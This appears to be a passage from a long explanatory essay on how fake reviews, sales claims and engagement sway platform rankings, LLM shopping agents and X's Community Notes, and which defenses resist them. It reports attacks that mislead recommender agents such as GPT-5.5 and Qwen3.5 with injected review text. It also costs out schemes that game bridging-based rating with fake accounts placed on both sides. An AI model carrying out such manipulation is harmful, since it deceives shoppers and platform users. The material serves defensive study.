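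In each category, the researchers took the product the model had ranked last and added one subjective sentence, with no detail about the product, to some of its reviews, changing nothing else. The product rose in the ranking with both models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, and rose further as more reviews included such a sentence.

They also tried a stronger attack that added invented claims about the product's features. The table shows how many places the last product climbed, depending on the share of its reviews that contained a false claim.

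| Model and defense | 20% of reviews | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no defense | 13 | 28 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5, cautionary prompt | 12 | 25 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5, repeated claims merged | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5, no defense | 18 | 33 | 44 |
| Qwen3.5, cautionary prompt | 16 | 24 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5, repeated claims merged | 12 | 14 | 16 |

Categories averaged 52 products, so a climb of 44 places would take the last product to about eighth. Products averaged about 63 reviews, so the 20% column corresponds to false claims in roughly 13 reviews per product. A real seller cannot edit customers' reviews and would have to post new ones, which might have a somewhat different effect.

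### Counting claims instead of repetitions

Hou and colleagues propose a defense with two steps. A language model first extracts claims from each review, recording an aspect of the product, an observation about it and whether the observation is positive or negative. It discards text that mentions no concrete aspect. It then merges claims that mean the same thing into one entry, which records only that at least one review made the claim. If 40 reviewers praise a phone's battery life in different words, the model that ranks the products receives one positive entry about battery life, and another 40 such reviews would not change it.

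With this defense, the last product climbed only two places when all its reviews carried the empty sentence. Without the merging step, it climbed 13 places with GPT-5.5 and 17 with Qwen3.5. The extraction step should have removed the empty sentences on its own, but apparently some got through as claims, and the merging limited their effect.

The defense does not check whether a claim is true, so a product with invented features still climbed 14 to 16 places. An attacker could also easily use a language model to invent many different advantages instead of repeating one.

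Merging also discards real evidence. If 200 buyers independently report that a hinge broke, the hinge is probably bad, but the merged entry is the same as for a single report. One fake complaint about a rival's hinge therefore has the same weight as 200 honest ones. The method treats all reviewers as one person, which is accurate only when one person controls all the accounts, as a seeder might.

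The loss did not make recommendations worse in the researchers' tests. On Taobao with GPT-5.5 and no attack, the defense raised the share of relevant products in the top ten from 56.0% to 57.1%. However, another language model judged relevance, and its judgments may not reflect everything a buyer would mind.

### One line about sales

A single sentence in a listing can mislead an agent. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models choose among several products, only one of which met all of a shopper's requirements. Each of the others missed one requirement, and the researchers added a false sales claim, such as more than 10,000 sold in the past month, to one of them.

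| Model | Correct choices without the claim | With the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5% | 71.0% |

Tang and colleagues give the largest drop as 24.5 percentage points, but their figures for Gemini 3 Pro are 28.5 points apart. Prompting GPT-4o to watch for such biases cut its drop from 19.5 points to 8.5. Training a model to reason did not remove the problem. Without the claim, a reasoning version of one small model was right 87.5% of the time and the ordinary version 82.5%, but with the claim both fell to 66.5%.

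The effect of false popularity depends heavily on the quality gap between the options. In a hiring version of the test, a false endorsement reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.5 points when the best candidate was ahead on one of three criteria. When the best candidate was ahead on two, accuracy stayed at about 99%. Lock-in among people also occurs mainly when the two options are close in appeal. False popularity is therefore most useful to a seller whose product is nearly as good as the best one.

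Success rates can hide how strong a cue is because they cannot exceed 100%. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured strength through price instead. They offered a model two closely matched products, added a sales claim or another cue to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, the model chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time for each of six cues, but the price increase that canceled the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

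The sales claims in the experiment ranged from "A popular choice" to first place with more than 100,000 customers. One of the models, Jev, gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. Most cues had little effect on it, but the strongest sales claims still influenced it. The size of the false number mattered for Jev, whereas people on Kickstarter and WeChat responded mainly to the first sign of approval.

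### Reviews, ratings and badges

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues also found that a larger false review count helped a product get chosen. They showed shopping agents pages of eight products and randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They estimated that doubling the number of reviews raises a product's chance of selection from 10% to about 13% with Claude Sonnet 4, 14% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 16% with GPT-4.1. Raising its rating by a tenth of a star has a slightly larger effect, increasing the chance to between 15% and 20%.

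The "Overall Pick" badge, which signals the store's endorsement, raised it to between 20% and 43%, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to about 8% or 9%. If a store awards the badge partly for sales or ratings, a seeder who wins it gains far more than from the false reviews alone.

### Are agents easier to fool than people?

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models and 30 people the same 50 pairs of products in a mock online store. Some products carried one of ten persuasive lines, such as "This product is a best seller!", a claim of more than 50,000 customers, an expert endorsement or an offer of free shipping. The table shows how many percentage points a higher rating or a persuasive line added to a product's chance of being chosen, for people and some of the models.

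| Who chose | Higher rating | Added line (average of all ten) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 13.4 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 7.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 1.4 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents were more susceptible than people on every measure. Their figures clearly support this for ratings, where the effect on people was too small to distinguish from zero. But nine of the 17 models responded less than people did to the added lines. When ratings and prices were identical, the lines had much larger effects on most models, up to 62 points for GPT-4o, but people did not take that version of the test. The human sample was also small.

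People's own taste gives them some protection that an agent often lacks. In van de Rijt's experiments, false majorities shrank because many people kept choosing what they liked. An agent with a vague request such as "find me good headphones" has little to weigh against the rating. Expert endorsements lost nearly all their effect when the researchers told six of the models that the user didn't trust experts, but decided almost every choice when the models were told that the user valued experts highly. A user can therefore protect an agent from a misleading cue with one sentence, but only if the user thinks of that cue.

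Agents have some advantages too, since they can read every review, or all the code in a skill, before choosing, while most people look at a few items near the top. Silverfort offers a plugin that has OpenClaw's language model check a skill's contents before installation. But reading more helps only if the extra material comes from someone other than the seller. In the experiment with repeated praise, reading the reviews misled the models.

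Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may respond differently. GPT-5.5 is newer, and false reviews still moved products up its ranking.

### Many copies of one shopper

People misjudge products in different ways, so their mistakes partly cancel out, but thousands of agents that run the same model may all make the same mistake. Suppose a false sales claim persuades 100 of every 1,000 human shoppers to switch to a worse product. If all 1,000 instead use agents built on one model, and the claim is just strong enough to change that model's choice, nearly all of them switch. Van de Rijt's lock-in condition then holds easily, because the next buyers pick the leader almost every time. The worse product would also have real sales by then, so removing the false claim might not end its lead.

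The evidence for this is still indirect. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, the agents never bought some brands of stapler. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Choices therefore cluster more than chance would predict, but copies of one model do not all buy the same thing. A routine update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted a substantial share of sales between products and switched the model's preference from the bottom row of the page to the top row. An update could presumably also correct a shared mistake in every copy at once, which no warning to human shoppers could do.

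Using a variety of models may not offer much protection against false sales claims, since all four models that Tang and colleagues compared lost at least 18 points of accuracy. These experiments cannot show whether a false lead would sustain itself, because one agent's choice never changed the figures that the next agent saw. A false lead could have sustained itself on ClawHub, where each real download that followed Silverfort's false ones could add to the total used to calculate the next agent's search score.

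## Ranking by quality per view instead of total popularity

ClawHub's search score grew with the number of downloads, so forged downloads could raise a skill's rank. Other ranking rules respond differently to the same fakes, as an example with two invented items can show. Item A has 1,000 views and 100 real likes, a like rate of 10%. Item B has 200 views and 10 real likes, a rate of 5%. A seeder then uses 150 fake accounts to view B once each and like it.

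The table compares three rules. Under the rule in the last row, the system shows each item to some randomly chosen viewers and counts only their likes.

| Ranking rule | A | B before the fakes | B after the fakes | What B needs to overtake A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total likes | 100 | 10 | 160 | 91 fake likes |
| Likes per view | 10% | 5% | 46% | 12 fake likes |
| Likes per view among randomly picked viewers | 10% | 5% | 5% | Fakes making up about 5% of the accounts the system picks from |

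The fake likes manipulate the rankings by total likes and likes per view, but not the ranking based on randomly picked viewers. Likes per view is even easier to manipulate than total likes here, because B has so few views that a dozen fake likes double its rate.

Ranking by likes per view has an advantage over ranking by total likes, which is that B's lead wears off. Real viewers still like B only 5% of the time, so its rate falls back to A's after another 2,500 real views, or after about 16 if the seeder sent only 12 fakes. Under total likes, B's lead keeps growing if first place brings more than twice as many views as second place, because A gains ten likes per 100 views and B gains five.

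### Sorting by estimated quality

In *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015) tested a similar change to Music Lab's chart in 400 simulations, each with 50 invented songs and 20,000 plays. The simulated visitors followed the model that Krumme and colleagues had fitted to the real experiment, in which a song's download count affects whether people play it but not whether they then download it.

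The software estimates a song's quality as its downloads divided by its plays, starting from ten trial plays. A song with 4 downloads in the trial and 16 in the next 90 plays drops from an estimated 40% to 20%. The software then picks the order of songs that should produce the most downloads from the next visitor. It does this by giving each song a score:

score = pull × (quality − average)

Pull is how strongly the song's title and download count attract plays, and average is the whole list's downloads per play.

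This ranking produced substantially more downloads than sorting by download count. When a song's title said nothing about its quality, the best song always got the most downloads, about ten times as many as any other. Under the download chart, the best song got very few downloads in some runs. When the best songs had the least appealing titles, the new ranking settled on one of the best four songs, though not always the best one. Abeliuk and colleagues explain that a download chart uses popularity twice, in the download counts people see and in the order of the list.

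None of the simulated visitors were fake, but we can use the formula to work out what fake downloads would do. Suppose a list averages 0.4 downloads per play and a weak song has 100 downloads from 500 plays. Its quality is 0.2, and if its pull is 100, its score is −20. Adding 300 fake downloads to the count without changing the quality estimate raises the pull to 400 and lowers the score to −80. The song drops further down the list because its high count would attract plays that lead to fewer downloads than average. But if the 300 fake downloads also register as plays, the estimated quality becomes 400/800, or 0.5, and the score rises to +40. That is higher than the score of 20 for a song with no fake downloads, a quality of 0.6 and a pull of 100.

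*Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2017) reports a later experiment with 1,621 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a list of ten science news stories, read one and could recommend it. The researchers divided the volunteers into 16 separate worlds of about 100 people, four for each way of presenting the list. Where they displayed popularity, a bar beside each story showed its number of recommendations relative to that of the most recommended story.

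| Order of the stories | Popularity shown | Top story's share of recommendations | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| By recommendations | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| By recommendations per view | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| By recommendations per view | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

When the researchers sorted by total recommendations, a different story won in each of the four worlds, and two of the winners were low-quality. In two worlds, the first story anyone recommended won, so a single fake recommendation at the start might have been enough to decide the winner. When they sorted by recommendations per view and showed the bars, two stories of similar quality shared the four wins, and results varied significantly less between worlds.

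The per-view rule used data that a real platform would not have. The researchers estimated quality from all 16 worlds together, so an early fluke in one world had little effect on the ranking. They acknowledge that a platform has only one world to learn from. They also found that a story's position did not change how often its readers recommended it, which must be true for a per-view measure to work. That test is weak because it had only about 16 readers for each combination of story and position.

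The strongest objection to per-view ranking is that fake accounts can give a weak item the like rate of a good one. B's like rate of 46% looks suspicious, so the seeder could add about 980 accounts that view B without liking it. This lowers B's rate to 12%, just above A's, and B stays ahead for about 530 more real views. The seeder can also attack A, since 1,001 views without a like push A's rate below B's real rate of 5%. At the price NATO's researchers found on X in 2025, those 1,001 views would cost less than seven cents.

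### A little popularity in the mix

A platform could instead rank mostly by quality and let popularity have a small influence. In the simulations by Ciampaglia and colleagues, the best mix let popularity decide about 30% of choices, provided that users paid moderate attention to lower-ranked items. More precisely, the chance of a popularity-driven choice falling on an item was proportional to

1 / rankᵃ

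The exponent a measures how quickly attention fades down the list. At a = 1, the first item gets twice as many of these choices as the second, and at a = 3 it gets eight times as many. The 30% mix helped only when a was close to 1. When attention faded more slowly, popularity only added noise to choices that were already good. Ciampaglia and colleagues suggest that platforms measure a from how engagement drops with position and then tune the mix.

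A seeder can exploit even the mix that is best for honest users. With 1,000 items and a = 1, the top item receives about 13% of the popularity-driven choices, or 4% of all choices, even if its quality is zero. The second-place item gets about 2% of all choices, and perfect quality would add at most 0.14%. A worthless item that a seeder lifts to first place therefore stays there permanently. The average quality of what people choose would barely change, so a platform that tracks only the average might not notice.

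*Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In its model, users can identify the best item only within a random subset. Popularity can still do serious harm, but if the ranking uses it carefully, a small effort by users is enough to align popularity perfectly with quality. The random subset matters because it gives buried items a chance to compete.

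### Shrinking the lead

Another option is to keep using popularity but reduce the advantage of a large count. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues, 2015) studies markets in which people try a product before deciding whether to buy it. A product's chance of being tried grows with its market share raised to a power r, the feedback exponent for this kind of market. At r = 0.5, the market works as if buyers saw the square root of past sales. Item B's 160 likes against A's 100 would become 12.6 against 10, which cuts B's lead from 60% to 26%.

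They prove that when r is below 1 and every product keeps a fixed position on the page, the market always settles at the same shares, whatever lead anyone had at the start. Each share is proportional to

(visibility × quality)^(1/(1 − r))

At r = 0.5, the power is 2. If A and B are equally visible, and A converts 10% of its viewers while B converts 5%, A ends up with 80% of the market, with or without the 150 fakes. At r = 0.75, the power is 4 and A's share rises to 94%. Above r = 1, an early lead can become permanent, as in the earlier two-item model.

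The proof requires fixed positions, and a chart sorted by popularity breaks that condition. Damping the popularity count is of little use unless the platform also stops sorting by it. Suppose r is still 0.5, but the leader moves to a top spot that is three times as visible. If A starts on top, it settles at 97% of the market. If the fakes put B there instead, B's visibility times quality is 0.15 against A's 0.10, and B settles at 69%. B therefore keeps the top spot, and its false lead lasts even though the count is damped.

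Even with fixed positions, the correction is slow. In a simulation with five songs, market shares settled after about 10,000 visitors, which may be far more than a post gets before it disappears from feeds. Damping can also discard useful information. In one of the paper's examples, a market with a square-root signal produced 0.83 purchases per visitor, compared with 0.86 when buyers saw no popularity signal.

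### Letting chance pick the audience

The rule in the last row of the first table depends on random exploration, in which the system shows some items to users picked at random instead of by predicted interest. A seeder can have an account like B at any time, but cannot control whether that account is picked. To bring B's rate up to A's 10%, fake accounts would have to make up about 5.3% of the randomly picked viewers. On a platform with a million real users, that takes about 56,000 fake accounts instead of 12.

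Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users, has done this on a large scale. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how the app selected a pool of 7,583 videos and a random group of users, and how the researchers removed bots from that group. For about two weeks, the system sometimes replaced a video in these users' recommendations with one drawn at random from the pool. The final data contain nearly 1.2 million such replacements, or about 156 per video.

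Gao and colleagues designed their procedure to collect unbiased data for research, not to protect against fakes, and a seeder could exploit it. The chance of a replacement was the same for every list, so an account that requested ten times as many lists received about ten times as many random videos. Fake accounts this active could therefore produce 5.3% of the random views with about 5,600 accounts instead of 56,000. Limiting how many random views each account contributes would close this gap, but it would not stop someone who really controls 5% of the accounts. The strongest objection to this design is that any fake accounts in the user base can also end up in the sample.

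This protection makes recommendations worse for users. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared random and normal recommendations on Kuaishou for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. People watched 13% of the average random video and 34% of the average recommended one. The comparison is inexact because the two kinds of view could differ in timing, list position and the viewer's mood. Taken at face value, it implies that making one video in 100 random would lower the average share watched by about 0.6%, from 34% to 33.8%.

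Guided exploration also tests unfamiliar items, but it loses less engagement because it shifts views toward the ones that do well. *Online Matching* (2023), a paper on a system at Google, reports a loss of only 0.05% in overall user engagement from exploring a stock of about ten million fresh videos. But fake responses can mislead a system that directs views this way. Pinterest's *PinEqualizer* (2026) evaluates exploration by the positive engagement that little-known posts receive, and a post that receives enough leaves the little-known group. This measure favors relevant posts over random ones and keeps the loss of engagement low, but fake engagement could also move a post out of that group unless Pinterest filters it out first.

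The benefits of exploration are also harder to measure than the engagement it loses. A normal test splits users into two groups and compares their engagement, so it detects the loss immediately. It misses the benefit of newly discovered videos, because both groups get recommendations from the same pool. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) therefore splits the videos as well as the users, and counts how many videos pass a set number of positive responses within a week or three months. A platform that runs only the normal test will tend to explore too little.

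Small random samples are also noisy. If A and B each get 100 random views, B comes out ahead by luck about 7% of the time. With 400 views each, this falls to about 0.3%. Giving 100 random views to each of ten million new videos would take a billion views, or about three for every daily user of an app the size of Kuaishou. A large platform can spare that many views, but 100 per video is enough only to distinguish items that differ as much as A and B do.

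### Asking people what they want to see

A platform can also ask viewers whether they want more posts like the one they just saw. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with Twitter's engagement ranking. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated every tweet without knowing which list it came from.

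Users liked the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking only slightly more overall (0.06 standard deviations) and liked its political tweets less (0.18 standard deviations). Its tweets also expressed more anger and more hostility toward the other political side. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with this ranking, so what people engage with differs from what they say they want.

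The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same. The feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had selected, so a platform choosing from millions of posts might get a different result.

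The study did not test manipulation, so any resistance to fakes is an inference. A like from a fake account does not count in a ranking based only on survey answers, but fake accounts can also answer surveys. If the platform surveys a random sample of B's 350 viewers, 150 of whom are fake, about 43% of the answers will be fake. The survey resists fakes only if the platform also chooses who sees the item, as in random exploration.

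A practical objection is that few people answer surveys. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences and would mostly have to predict them from behavior such as likes and watch time. Fake behavior could then influence the predictions.

If engagement has to stand in for preference, it matters which kind the platform counts. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, suggest judging each behavior by how well it shows that people value an item, how hard producers find it to manipulate, and how reliably the software can predict it. If nobody manipulates anything, the best weight for users is proportional to

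difference between good and bad items / variance of the prediction

If likes differ by 0.3 between good and bad items with a variance of 0.3, and clicks differ by 0.1 with a variance of 0.05, clicks deserve twice the weight of likes, even though likes are better evidence of value.

In their model, two rival producers can both pay to attract more engagement, for example with misleading titles. They end up spending the same amount, so their efforts cancel out and the better item is as likely to rank first as if neither had paid. How easily producers can manipulate a behavior therefore affects their costs but not the user's results. When only one side buys fakes, the efforts don't cancel out, and a platform has good reason to give less weight to whatever is cheapest to fake, even if this makes its predictions noisier.

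### Hiding the numbers

A platform can also hide the counts, which removes the visible-count effect but leaves the ranking effect. B still moves ahead with 91 fake likes if the platform ranks by total likes, and with 12 if it ranks by likes per view.

Hiding the counts can shorten the lead, however. On the news site that Muchnik, Aral and Taylor studied, a false up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to up-vote a comment. If B's inflated count had a similar effect on all its viewers, their like rate would rise from 5% to 6.6%. In a ranking by likes per view, the 150 fakes would then keep B ahead for about 3,700 real views, compared with 2,500 if the counts were hidden.

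The science-story experiment also suggests that the displayed numbers matter less than the order of the stories. Hiding the bars while sorting by recommendations per view cut the top story's share of recommendations from 35% to 27%. Even when the order was random and the bars were hidden, whichever story came first received about 30% of the clicks. The 2017 paper also cites work by Hogg and Lerman, who estimated that seeing other people's choices had roughly half as much influence on an item's popularity as its position and content did.

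The main objection to hiding counts is that genuine counts are useful. In the Music Lab simulations, the quality-based ranking produced more downloads when visitors could see the counts than when they could not, because the counts helped people find songs they wanted to keep. Hiding counts also makes it harder for outsiders to detect manipulation. Romania's interior ministry relied on public metrics to date the surge in Georgescu's TikTok views.

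## Community Notes: requiring approval from people who usually disagree

A like has the same weight whoever gives it, even if a platform ranks by likes per view or hides the counts. Bridging-based ranking rewards approval from people who usually disagree instead of total approval, so a thousand likes from one camp may raise a post's rank less than twenty likes spread across two.

The largest deployment of this idea is Community Notes, the system that attaches corrections and context to misleading posts on X. Contributors, who are ordinary users with a verified phone number, write the notes and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if its software finds that raters with different views agree that it is helpful, and about nine in ten notes are never shown to everyone. Meta has built a version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads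 on X's published algorithm. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, the company uses the notes instead of outside fact-checkers.

### Splitting a rating into its causes

The software counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then looks for the values that best predict every rating on record:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ, the overall mean, is a starting level that all ratings share.
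- iᵤ, the rater intercept, is how generous this rater tends to be.
- fᵤ, the rater factor, is the rater's position on a single axis of disagreement. The software infers it from past ratings and doesn't know anyone's politics, though the axis usually turns out to be political.
- fₙ, the note factor, is the end of that axis to which the note appeals.
- iₙ, the note intercept, is the helpfulness left over once the other terms have explained what they can.

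The fit minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty weight is 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors, so the fit attributes approval to partisanship whenever partisanship can explain it. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X refits the model every hour to about three million notes and 1.5 million raters. The main test for showing a note is an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5. Other checks apply, and since November 2025 a second model has been able to approve notes with fewer ratings.

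### A hundred approvals against twenty

Suppose that raters on one side have a factor of 0.5 and those on the other −0.5, and that the overall mean and the rater's generosity together predict a rating of 0.34. An approval counts as 1, so each one leaves 0.66 for the note's intercept and factor to explain. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on a note's intercept works like nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. The penalty on its factor is a fifth as strong.

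If 100 approvals all come from one side, an intercept of 0.66 would fit them, with a penalty of 3.9. An intercept of 0.28 with a factor of 0.71 fits them almost as well and brings the total down to 1.7, so the software selects that combination. If ten approvals come from each side, a factor doesn't help, because whatever it adds to the prediction for one side it subtracts for the other. The intercept alone has to fit the approvals, so it rises to 0.46.

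| Ratings | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 approvals from one side | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| A million approvals from one side | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 100 approvals from one side, 10 disapprovals from the other | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 10 approvals from each side | 0.46 | 0 |
| 100 approvals from one side, 2 from the other | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Approvals from one side alone cannot raise a note's score above 0.29, so like-minded fake accounts cannot push a note over the threshold by themselves, however many there are. In the last row, though, two approvals from the other side lift a one-sided note just over the threshold. That is presumably one reason X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side.

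In the example, seven approvals from each side are enough to reach 0.40 if nobody objects. In the last section, a seeder needed 91 fake likes to win under a ranking by total likes. Bridging requires fewer accounts, but the two sides have to look as though they disagree.

### The first evaluation

Twitter launched the system as Birdwatch in January 2021 and at first showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. The note in the third row of the table would have passed with 91% approval, although everyone on one side rejected it. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the bridging model that replaced this rule and the surveys Twitter used to test it.

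The surveys showed Twitter users potentially misleading tweets, some with a note and some without. In December 2021, notes chosen by the old rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, and notes chosen by the new model made them 41% less likely. Republicans in particular found the new model's choices more helpful, by about ten percentage points. In April 2022, the reduction in agreement was only 26%. The first survey was also used to choose the best of several candidate algorithms, which tends to make the chosen one look better than it is, and the second included notes that scored too low for public display. In a live test on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

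Twitter's own staff did all of this research, using notes from a small pilot. It is decent evidence that bridging picks better notes than a supermajority does when raters are mostly honest, but it doesn't show what happens when some raters are dishonest.

### Buying agreement from both sides

A rater's position on the axis depends only on their past ratings. Someone who controls several accounts can therefore build rating histories that place the accounts on opposite sides, then have them all approve the same note. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Stanford researchers and X's Community Notes staff, used simulations on X's public data from January 2025 to measure how well this would work.

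The researchers gave 100 simulated accounts about 100 ratings each, which spread the accounts over most of the range that real raters occupy. For each recent note, they estimated the fewest extra ratings needed to push its intercept above 0.40.

| Notes with an intercept below | Could pass with fewer than 10 extra ratings |
|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% |
| 0.24 (the median) | 7.0% to 10.7% |
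| 0.40 (the display threshold) | 27.2% to 31.6% |

The lower figures use the positions that the simulated accounts actually reached, while the paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes more extreme positions. The risk is with mediocre notes that already have some support, not with notes that raters clearly dislike.

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for ten phone plans at $3 a month. Their estimate leaves out the labor of building the accounts' rating histories. At their assumed wage of about five cents per rating, 100 earlier ratings by each of ten accounts would add about $50. An operator could spread both costs over many notes, but a group of accounts that keeps approving the same notes becomes easier to spot.

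The simulation covers only the core model. X also searches for raters who act together and recomputes scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. As a result of this research, it also checks a note's score against ratings from randomly chosen contributors and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. When X samples 1% of contributors, an operator needs about 100 times as many accounts to have the same number in the sample, which raises the price of a note from $30 to about $3,000. Random exploration protects a feed in the same way.

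Getting a bad note displayed could also lead to its removal, because public display attracts new raters, whose ratings can take it down again. After two weeks, however, X locks a note's status, so a false consensus that lasts that long becomes permanent.

### Keeping a good note out

Suppressing a note takes less effort than promoting one. In the table's example, three disapprovals suppress the note that had ten approvals from each side. Laprevotte simulated small groups of established accounts acting against X's current system. A single account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts working together could promote only 4.0% of theirs.

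*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many dishonest raters it takes to suppress helpful notes, using X's published code and simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. The dishonest raters can tell which notes are helpful, mark down the ones they target, and rate the rest honestly. When they made up about 12% of all raters and targeted every helpful note, the system stopped publishing helpful notes. When they targeted only helpful notes that leaned one way, they had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of those, and notes that leaned the other way were unaffected.

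X tries to exclude raters whose judgments often differ from the final outcome. In simulations, the system collapsed once there were enough dishonest raters to shift that outcome, and the filter then no longer excluded them as outliers. Polarization among honest raters made the problem worse. Dishonest raters making up 5% to 19% of all raters could suppress nine in ten targeted notes, depending on how divided the honest raters were and whose notes they chose to rate.

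Five percent of 1.5 million raters is 75,000 accounts, so disrupting all of Community Notes would take a huge operation. Blocking one particular note would take far fewer accounts, because its outcome depends on the few dozen raters who happen to see it.

Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that disputed an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned helpful status about three hours after its author proposed it. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and a day later the note had lost its status. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it, because honest raters might also have changed their minds. The Tow Center, which investigated the case, found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another. The subscribers were presumably real people, so a search for fake accounts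 would have found nothing.

### Giving raters different weights

Once the model has allowed for a rater's generosity and position, it gives every rater the same influence on the note's score. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, replace the note intercept in the formula with

ρᵤ × iₙ

where ρᵤ measures how closely a rater's past ratings followed the quality of notes after accounting for the rater's position. A careless or purely partisan rater gets a value below 1 and has less influence on the score.

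Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. They picked groups of 10 to 80 partisan raters and had each group mark down good notes from the other side. The attacks moved the notes' scores 8% to 39% less under the new model than under the standard one. It also needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, which matters because a note decided sooner can still reach readers.

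The attackers in this test were real raters with real histories, and they had not prepared for the new rule. Weighting gives raters with bad records less influence and those with good records more. An operator who did prepare could therefore rate honestly for months to earn a high weight, then use it on the one note that mattered.

### Notes that run out of raters

The defenses against manipulation also delay honest notes. Because the intercept starts with the equivalent of nine ratings of zero, a new note needs many ratings as well as agreement. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that passed every check in the core model except the intercept. A third of them would eventually have passed if they had kept receiving ratings like those they already had. But 44% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

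Truong and colleagues' simulation suggests that many helpful notes go unpublished because ratings are missing. When every simulated rater rated every note, the system left only 1.3% of helpful notes unpublished. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it left at least 30% unpublished, even though all the raters were honest. Published notes on X appear an average of 26 hours after the post, and past studies found that about 80% of a post's engagement has already happened by then. Someone seeding a false post may therefore not need to attack the note for the post to spread.

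Laprevotte proposes publishing a note as soon as the evidence for it is at least as strong as it was for five notes that X has already published. The comparison covers support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. Adding this rule to X's current system would publish 39% more notes. For notes that both systems publish, the rule would act a median of 0.9 hours sooner. It would make notes harder for a single account to suppress but easier for a group to promote. One account could suppress 5.6% of its targets instead of 24.4%, while five accounts could promote 17.7% of theirs instead of 4.0%.

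### Software writes, people rate

In late 2025, X began to let AI-run accounts write notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this, with both people and language models writing notes but only people rating them. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers the first seven months, to March 2026, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. These made up 7.4% of all notes but 13.9% of those X displayed. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones.

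*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of one AI writer, found the opposite. X displayed 13.1% of the AI writer's notes and 18.0% of the human notes, though raters rejected only 1.1% of the AI writer's notes and 4.1% of the human ones. The AI writer submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings. X also displayed the human notes in this test at twice the average rate for human notes in the R Street Institute's data, so the two comparisons probably involve different kinds of notes.

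Neither result suggests that AI writers are cheating. Raters were less likely to call the AI notes biased or speculative, and bridging rewards neutral wording. The risk lies in volume and concentration. Monthly output rose from 93 AI notes to 8,109 within five months, and the public doesn't know who operates the accounts. Raters are scarce, and they flagged AI notes as unnecessary about 277,000 times. If AI writers keep adding notes faster than people join to rate them, each note will get fewer ratings, and a handful of coordinated accounts will decide the outcome of more notes.

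This arrangement relies on human raters as its safeguard. Selvam and colleagues report that no platform with such notes offers a public API for submitting ratings, but software could still operate an ordinary account. That would remove most of the labor of building rating histories on both sides, though an attacker would still need phone numbers and risk detection.

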